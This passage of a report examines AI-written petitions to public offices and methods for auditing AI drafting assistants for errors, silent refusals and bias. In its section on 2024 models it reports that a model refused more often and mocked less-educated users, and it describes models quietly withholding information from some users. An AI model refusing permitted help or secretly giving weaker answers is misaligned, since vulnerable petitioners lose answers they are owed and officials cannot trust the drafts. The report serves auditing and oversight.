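These accounts are useful evidence of what officials are experiencing, but they come from people who want relief from the work or money to do it. The hard figures are less dramatic. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025-26, but this was only 5% above the previous peak, according to a summary of the Guardian report by the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). The GMB union said that cases in some MPs' offices had at least doubled, and local government lawyers told the BBC that councils would need twice as many staff to keep up. Nobody seems to have published how many minutes an AI-written petition takes compared with an ordinary one, which an office would need to know to calculate its queue.

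The increase is also partly good, because some of these people already had valid complaints but couldn't put them into writing. The BBC's report mentions neurodivergent people in particular. If AI helps someone claim money they were already legally entitled to, the office has more work because it used to serve that person badly.

### Making it harder to complain, or easier to answer

An office under pressure can reduce the number of petitions or increase the number it can handle. Governments added obstacles such as fees, identity checks or limits on submissions in 14 of the 84 cases, and introduced their own AI tools in 21. In another 13, they made small changes to the service itself, such as adding a way to check whether a case number is real.

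Obstacles to filing quickly reduce the number of submissions. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments to a consultation. But Schmitz and colleagues warn that such measures mostly deter people who are poorer, less confident online or otherwise vulnerable. A fee might bring the example office back from 300 petitions a day to 200, and its figures would look better. The 100 people who gave up might include Ms Hale, who can't pay her rent, while a company that files claims for profit would pay the fee.

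Limits on the number of petitions per person are fairer to people who write once, but they don't prevent someone from sending a 200-page letter. Some British bodies are setting word limits or requiring a fixed form. A limit of 1,000 words would leave plenty of room for Ms Hale's three questions. It could exclude someone with a complicated history or a disability, so the office should let people ask for an exception or explain the problem by phone.

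British law already lets authorities refuse information requests that would cost too much or are vexatious. Local Government Lawyer notes that lawmakers didn't design these powers for machine-written requests, and that under guidance from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), authorities should consider a request's burden, motive and value, whoever or whatever wrote it. This seems right, because a badly written request can still be a serious one. The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026) says the regulator wanted to keep access effective for everyone and the service workable. The ICO's *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence* also offers wording for authorities' websites that asks people to check that an AI-drafted request reflects the information they need.

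Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* gives the most practical advice. If an official can understand the problem, it doesn't matter whether AI wrote the complaint. If the problem is unclear, the official should phone or write to ask the person to explain in their own words what happened and what they want. The Ombudsman has put a similar request at the top of its own complaint form, and suggests giving people a simple AI prompt for writing a clear complaint.

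A phone call takes time but may save more. Suppose that, in the example with longer petitions, a five-minute call cuts the remaining work from 45 minutes to 30. The officials could then handle about 34 cases a day instead of 27, and the wait after 20 days would be about nine days instead of 17.5. An office shouldn't close a petition just because the person didn't pick up, since that would make the call another obstacle.

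Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. This would speed up the light checks, but it wouldn't shorten the queue for full handling unless the summaries also saved time on escalated cases. It might lengthen that queue, because the model can miss more points and repeat more invented law when a complaint is longer, so more drafts would exceed the threshold. The office would also need to repeat its conformal test, because its older test petitions would no longer resemble its mail.

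Other proposals would make some petitions unnecessary. In *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), the civic technology charity mySociety observes that public services have long rationed access by making it tedious or difficult. It warns against recreating those barriers without thinking and prefers remedies that benefit many people at once. For example, if 50 petitioners ask why the council changed a payment date, the council could publish the reason and write to everyone affected.

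Tom Loosemore, who writes about digital government, goes further in *The end to governing in prose* (2026). He argues that adding staff and obstacles won't be enough, because convincing claims now take no effort to write. He wants the government, with people's consent, to use the information it already holds to offer them what they seem entitled to and ask them to correct any mistakes. Ms Hale's council could have told her on 1 December that her recorded earnings had risen, shown her the figures and asked whether they were right. She might then not have needed to send her email.

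Schmitz and colleagues also favour redesigning services, but they expect it to take years and often to need new laws, so it can't help an office whose queue is already too long. Another drawback, which Loosemore accepts, is that a proactive system needs rules a machine can apply. People whose circumstances don't fit those rules would still have to write in, so a larger share of the remaining petitions would need an official.

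## Auditing replies for errors, silent refusals and unequal treatment

Long before officials had drafting assistants, they treated petitioners unequally. To check whether its assistant is fair, an office should therefore first examine how its staff answer the same mail without it.

### An email experiment with 19,079 offices

*Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, 2017) measured unequal treatment by local government in the United States. In spring 2015 the researchers emailed 19,079 offices, mostly school districts, libraries and sheriffs, with simple questions, such as what the opening hours were or which documents a parent needs to enrol a child. They assigned the sender's name at random. Half the emails came from Jake Mueller or Greg Walsh, names that Americans associate with white men, and half from DeShawn Jackson or Tyrone Washington, which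 they associate with black men.

The offices answered 71.66% of the emails with white names and 67.96% of those with black names, a gap of 3.7 percentage points. Among sheriffs, the gap was 7.4 points. Replies to black names were less likely to include a greeting or the sender's name (67.9% against 73.5%), but they were just as long and came just as quickly.

The researchers tested whether officials had taken the black names as a sign of poverty and expected a poorer person to need more help. Six weeks later, they wrote to the offices again and signed every email as an estate agent, a middle-income job. The gap stayed at 3.7 points. The gap was smaller in counties where more of the workforce was black. The researchers conclude that prejudice is the likelier cause, though they accept that some officials may never have noticed the signature.

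The experiment used only two names per group, all men's names, and Tyrone Washington got fewer replies than DeShawn Jackson. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The questions involved no personal file, so the result doesn't show how officials handle a stopped benefit like Ms Hale's.

About 30% of all the emails got no reply, which is a much bigger failure than the gap between the groups. A drafting assistant might reduce both because it can draft a reply to every email, but it won't help if officials still choose whose drafts to send.

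### Tests of models from 2024

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested Claude Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Each question followed a short biography of the user, except in a control condition with no biography. Claude Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a foreign user with little education, compared with 3.61% in the control condition. Refusal rates for the other two models hardly changed, but all three gave fewer correct answers about misconceptions to users with less education or weaker English.

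In one refusal, Claude explained that the question seemed outside the user's experience of life in a small village, though it had answered the same question correctly for other users. When the researchers read through the refusals, they also found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users.

The biographies were mostly model-written caricatures, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way. But petitioners often do, and someone who explains that she left school at 14 and came from Iran in 2019 may be giving the office facts it needs.

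In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took descriptions of 617 older people in London from social workers' real records, made a second version of each with the gender swapped, and had four models summarise both. Llama 3 treated men and women alike, but Google's Gemma used "disabled" 18 times about men and once about women, and "unable" 373 times about men and 276 about women. In one pair of summaries, the man had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "health complications".

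Gemma rarely invented anything, but it left things out of the women's summaries, and an official who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect that. Councils allocate care by need, and these summaries made the same needs look smaller. Rickman didn't measure whether anyone got less care as a result.

Offices have since moved to newer models, so the figures from both studies are out of date. The study designs are still useful, as is the comparison between Llama 3 and Gemma, which were released in the same year but behaved quite differently on the same records.

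### Newer models and mostly null results

Tests that change only a person's name now tend to find little difference in how models treat people. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models judged job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The files came from *AgentFairBench* (2026), a pilot in which files with names suggesting white men scored lowest. The pilot's researchers said this was the finding they most expected a replication to overturn.

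*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reported a similar result for 17 models in 24 configurations. None of the 1,386 comparisons between patients showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Pain ratings were practically equal, but the evidence on strong painkillers was weaker because part of the study could have missed a gap of 20 percentage points.

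However, the models differed widely from one another. The same patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another, though differences in software and prompts explain some of this. By analogy, two neighbouring councils with different assistants could treat Ms Hale more unequally than either assistant treats two petitioners with different names, and an audit inside one office can't detect that.

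Libraries are closer to a petition office. Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, had three small open models answer thousands of emails to librarians, then trained software to guess the sender's race from the reply. The software did no better than chance. The one clear difference by sex was that Llama 3.1, writing as a university librarian, began with "Dear" for 66% of women and 48% of men. An earlier test, *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025), found almost no differences by race in replies from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 either. Wang and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which human librarians gave less complete and less courteous answers to people with African American or Arab-sounding names. Their own method compares only the choice of words, so it would not detect whether one group got more wrong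 answers.

Other recent tests did find unequal treatment. For *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 19,800 outputs from 11 frontier models. The caller's or suspect's group made little difference when a call described a clearly serious or clearly minor incident, but bias appeared when the seriousness was ambiguous, most strongly for religious appearance. This matters for escalation because borderline petitions are the ones where the assistant's judgement decides who gets an official. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports racial stereotypes across 19 models that labelled texts, a task much like sorting incoming mail.

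How a person writes may now matter more than their name. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) wrote the same requests at different levels of English and gave 5,000 of them to 34 open-weight models. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but they gave worse answers to less fluent requests. Answer quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale for each point a request gained on one of the four-point fluency scales. By comparison, making a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points. The effects are small, but a weak writer usually scores low on several fluency scales at once.

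In that study, one model wrote the weaker English and another marked the answers, and its marks agreed only moderately with those of human markers. The finding still fits other evidence. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus gave worse replies to messages in minority dialects of English, and that typing errors widened the gap.

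An office has to test its own assistant for bias on the kind of mail it receives, because it can't rely on a published ranking to identify the fairest model. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten testing tools to ten frontier models, and the tools generally differed on which models were more biased.

### An audit for errors

In the simplest audit, an auditor checks replies the office has already sent against the law and the file. The sample must be random, because if managers choose the replies, or the auditor looks only at those that drew a complaint, the result won't show how often the office is wrong.

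Suppose the auditor checks n letters and finds no material error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an auditor checks 300 letters and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. A sample of 30 with no errors only shows that the rate is probably below 10%, which is little reassurance for an office that sends thousands of letters. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%.

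These limits assume that the auditor catches every error. The doctors in the simulated inbox missed about two-thirds of the errors, and an auditor with more time should do better but will still miss some. If the auditor catches two errors in three, a sample of 300 in which none are found supports a limit no lower than 1.5%. The office can measure the catch rate by adding a few letters with known errors to the sample. It should also hide who wrote each draft, since an auditor who distrusts the software may read its letters more strictly.

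A purely random sample contains few of the letters that do the most harm, so the office should take extra ones from the risky groups. These could include refusals, replies sent in the last two days before a deadline and drafts about a rule that has just changed. Suppose the office sends 10,000 letters a month, of which 1,000 are risky:

| Group | Letters sent | Letters checked | Errors found | Error rate |
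|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 300 | 2 | 0.7% |
| Risky | 1,000 | 150 | 12 | 8% |

It would be wrong to add these up and report 14 errors in 450 letters, or 3.1%, because the sample contains far too many risky letters. The office has to weight each group by its share of the mail:

0.9 × 0.67% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.4%

About 140 people a month get a materially wrong letter, and 80 of them are in the risky tenth. The manager can use these figures to decide where to add more checking.

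This audit takes about 83 hours a month at 11 minutes a letter, the estimate used earlier for a proper check. If the assistant cuts drafting and checking from 30 minutes a letter to 12, it saves 3,000 hours on the same mail, and the audit would use less than 3% of that saving.

A software error also tends to repeat. An assistant with an outdated rule will put the same wrong appeal deadline in every letter on the subject, while an official who misremembers the deadline may get only a few letters wrong. When the auditor finds an error, someone should search for other letters containing the same sentence and write to their recipients. The count also has to start again whenever the model or the law changes.

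### An audit for silent refusals

A sample of sent letters can't reveal petitions that nobody answered, so the office has to account for every petition. Each one should end in a reply on the merits, a transfer that the other body has confirmed, or a recorded refusal to deal with it, such as a notice that the office has closed a repeated complaint. Until then the petition is still open, even if the office has sent an interim reply.

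Suppose an office starts the month with 500 open petitions and receives another 4,000:

| Where the 4,500 petitions ended | Number |
|---|---|
| Reply on the merits, with proof of sending | 3,620 |
| Transfer that the other body confirmed | 210 |
| Recorded refusal, with notice to the petitioner | 130 |
| Still open | 480 |
| No recorded ending | 60 |

The auditor opens all 60 in the last group. Some will be harmless duplicates. Others may be letters that an official approved but never sent, or emails that a filter labelled as abusive.

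The figure of 4,000 must come from the mail server, the web form and the post room, not from the case system. If a triage model discards an email before anyone registers it, the case system's totals will still add up without it. Proof of sending should come from the outgoing mail log, excluding messages that bounced. When software groups similar petitions, as in South Korea, each petition still needs its own outcome.

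A reply can also avoid the question. To find such replies, one reader lists the points in a random sample of petitions without seeing the replies, and a second reader marks each point as answered, refused with a reason or ignored. The office should report the share of letters that ignore any point, because an average over all points understates the problem. If an office deals with 95% of points and a typical petition has three, about 14% of letters leave something out (1 − 0.95³). A second model could do both steps for every closed case, provided that people check a sample of the letters it passes as complete.

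It is harder to tell whether an assistant that gave a thin answer withheld information or was unable to provide it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define withholding as a model answering a question correctly for some users and failing to for others, which suggests a test. An auditor can resubmit the petition several times with the personal details removed and compare the drafts. If the assistant explains the appeal procedure in full to an anonymous petitioner but omits it for this one, it was able to provide the information and didn't. The auditor can also compare subjects. If replies about parking cover nearly every point while replies to complaints against the office itself cover two-thirds, someone should find out why, though complaints may be harder to answer.

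Counting open refusals is not enough, because recent models rarely refuse outright. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% of open-ended medical questions across nine languages, compared with 0.44% for the older GPT-4o, which reached 2% in Zulu. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), ten recent systems refused in 82 of 29,140 evaluations, mostly on safety topics. Neither study compared users with different levels of education, so neither can show whether the gap from 2024 has closed. *HealMed* also counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained nothing of substance, so it would not have counted a polite but nearly useless paragraph.

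### Developers' rules on open refusal

Two of the largest developers tell their models not to hold back in secret. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. According to a passage quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It must not deliver weaker work while implying that the work is its best. It may keep its reasons to itself, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector".

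OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also says that a model should be open about declining all or part of a task, and it treats a watered-down answer presented as a full one as a form of deception. It too lets the model decline without giving a reason in some cases.

These rules are sensible, but they protect the model's user, who in a petition office is the official. An assistant follows its developer's rules if it tells the official that it won't draft part of a reply. But if the official neither fills the gap nor tells Ms Hale about it, she won't find out. The office should therefore have its software record every full or partial refusal and escalate the petition automatically.

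Letting an assistant keep its reasons for declining private doesn't suit public offices either. Many of them must give reasons when they refuse a request, and "the assistant declined" is not a reason in law, so an official has to supply one or answer the question. A developer's document describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the office has to test whether a particular assistant behaves that way on questions about housing benefit.

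### An audit for unequal treatment

The email experiment is a good model for this audit. The auditor writes pairs of petitions that are identical except for one trait, such as the sender's apparent ethnicity, sex or fluency, and compares what comes back:

| Outcome | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Reply | Share that got a reply on the merits by the deadline |
| Delay | Working days from registration |
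| Substance | Points answered, errors, and options or appeal rights mentioned |
| Tone | Ratings by readers who can't see the name |
| Escalation | Share that an official handled in full |

Escalating a petition to a human usually means a better answer but a longer wait, so a group whose petitions the assistant escalates more often could be better or worse off.

Small gaps take a lot of petitions to detect. If the office answers a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other, the number needed in each group is:

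n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, which leaves a 20% risk of missing a real gap of that size.

| Reply rates | Petitions needed per group |
|---|---|
| 72% and 62% | about 340 |
| 72% and 68% | about 2,050 |
| 72% and 70% | about 8,100 |

Detecting a gap like the one among American offices therefore takes about 4,100 test petitions. Giulietti and colleagues found no significant gap among county clerks, but they wrote to only 616 of them. By the same formula, they could reliably detect only a gap of around ten points or more, so those clerks may have discriminated as much as the school districts did.

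An office can test the assistant alone with far fewer petitions, because it can give the same model both versions of each petition in a copy of the system. Only pairs with different outcomes then count in the comparison. Suppose the assistant escalates only the first version in 7% of pairs and only the second in 3%. The gap is again four points, but about 490 pairs are enough to detect it.

Some of those differences would have appeared anyway, because models often answer the same prompt differently when it is repeated. Young and Matthews cite a clinical assistant that changed its action in 8.7% of repeat runs with nothing altered. The auditor should first measure this background rate by running each petition twice. If the assistant gives different replies in 9% of identical pairs, then a 9% rate in pairs with different names is no evidence of bias, unless the changes mostly go against one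 group.

An audit's result also depends on how it signals a user's group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a plain label in 14.8 million prompts. Names produced almost no difference between black and white users, but dialect and labels often did. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, which group did better depended on the signal. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found the strongest bias with explicit labels, which are also the least natural signal. An auditor who tests only names could therefore approve an assistant that treats dialect speakers badly. An audit also needs several names for each group, because the effect of one unusual name can be mistaken for a group effect.

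The test petitions should include borderline cases, such as a tenant who writes that the boiler is "making a strange noise again". Guey and colleagues saw bias fade when the right priority was obvious, so an audit that used only petitions about library opening hours and imminent evictions would probably find equal treatment.

The test petitions also need to look like ordinary mail. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented four applications side by side that differed only in the name, the models ranked them equal every time and nearly always identified the exercise as a bias test. Petitions are harder to identify as tests when they are sent separately and mixed in with others.

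Testing five outcomes across four traits takes 20 comparisons. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an average of one will look significant by chance if there are no real differences. The auditor should name the main comparison in advance and correct the others for multiple testing. The auditor should also test any software used to score tone. Rickman had to discard one such tool because it gave different scores to texts that were identical except for gender.

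### Is writing style a fair reason for a different reply?

Some differences between replies help the petitioner. A person who writes in short, simple sentences may prefer a reply in the same style, and someone who leaves out their case number should be asked for it. A solicitor who cites a regulation can reasonably expect a reply that discusses it. Requiring identical replies would make letters worse for nearly everyone.

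A petitioner's writing style should probably affect only the wording of the reply. Two people with the same facts should get the same decision, appeal deadline and list of options, even if one reply is worded more plainly. Style is closely tied to schooling, first language and disability, so an assistant that gives less help to clumsy writers gives less to people with little schooling, second-language writers and disabled people, even if it isn't told who they are. These people are also the least likely to notice what is missing.

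A vague petition contains less information, which is a reason to ask a question or phone the person but doesn't justify sending a vague answer and closing the case. Zhou and colleagues found that the content of a request was among the factors that mattered most for the quality of the answer, alongside spelling and punctuation. Spelling can hardly justify a thinner answer when the official understands the request.

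Listing a petition's points before drafting, as the Korean assistant does, may reduce the effect. The auditor can check whether a fluent and a clumsy version of the same petition produce the same list.

Giulietti and colleagues suggest forms that hide the sender's name. This is easy for a drafting assistant, since code can remove the name before the model sees the petition and put it back in the finished letter. The petitioner's dialect would still show, and removing every personal detail would be a mistake because the assistant could miss a benefit that depends on age or disability.

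### Privacy and the cost of test petitions

All three audits need records, and auditors have to open real files to check the letters. Those files contain petitions, which include some of the most private things people tell the state. An office can limit the intrusion by having auditors work inside the case system, follow the same confidentiality rules as officials, and publish only totals. It also has to keep drafts long enough to audit them, which the Crown Prosecution Service, for example, does not do.

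Auditors who use matched petitions invent the petitioners and choose the trait to test, such as ethnicity, so they don't need data about real people. To compare real petitioners by ethnicity, the office would have to know each person's ethnicity or guess it from the name. Many offices have no good reason to hold that information, and the guesses would often be wrong.

However, the invented petitions take up officials' time, so real petitioners wait longer. In an office that receives 4,000 petitions a month, a live test with 4,100 would double a month's mail. A light check of three minutes each would take 205 hours. Giulietti and colleagues kept the burden low by asking easy questions and sending each office only two emails.

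It makes sense to run most tests in a copy of the system, with invented case files, and keep live tests small. Only a live test covers the whole process, including the mail filter and the official who decides what to send. But an auditor should never send a live petition that describes an emergency, because staff might leave a real emergency to deal with it. Staff should know that tests take place but not which petitions are tests, and the results shouldn't count against individual officials.

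### Who should do the auditing

The office can start auditing at once because it has the files and knows the law, and it can correct a wrong letter the same day. But it also has the most to lose from a bad result, and if its ranking depends on closing cases quickly, as in India, it has a reason not to examine closed cases carefully. Its figures are more believable if an outsider chooses and rechecks part of the sample, perhaps 30 of the 450 letters.

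An ombudsman is a natural choice to audit the replies, being independent and used to reading case files. But an ombudsman who works only from complaints will almost inevitably miss silent refusals, because the people affected often don't know they have anything to complain about. The ombudsman would need the power to draw its own random sample and to see the monthly reconciliation. Many ombudsmen also already have a backlog of cases.

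A national audit body is best placed to run live tests for unequal treatment. Few single offices could handle 4,100 test petitions, but 410 offices could take ten each without much trouble. A national body can also compare offices that use different models, and the pain study found by far the largest differences between models. However, ten petitions are far too few to assess any one office, so the results would describe the country as a whole, and each office would still have to test its own assistant.

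The first audit should take place before the assistant goes live, whoever conducts it, perhaps as part of an impact assessment like the one South Korea plans. Otherwise, an office that later finds a four-point gap can't tell whether the model introduced it or learned it from years of letters by the office's own officials.
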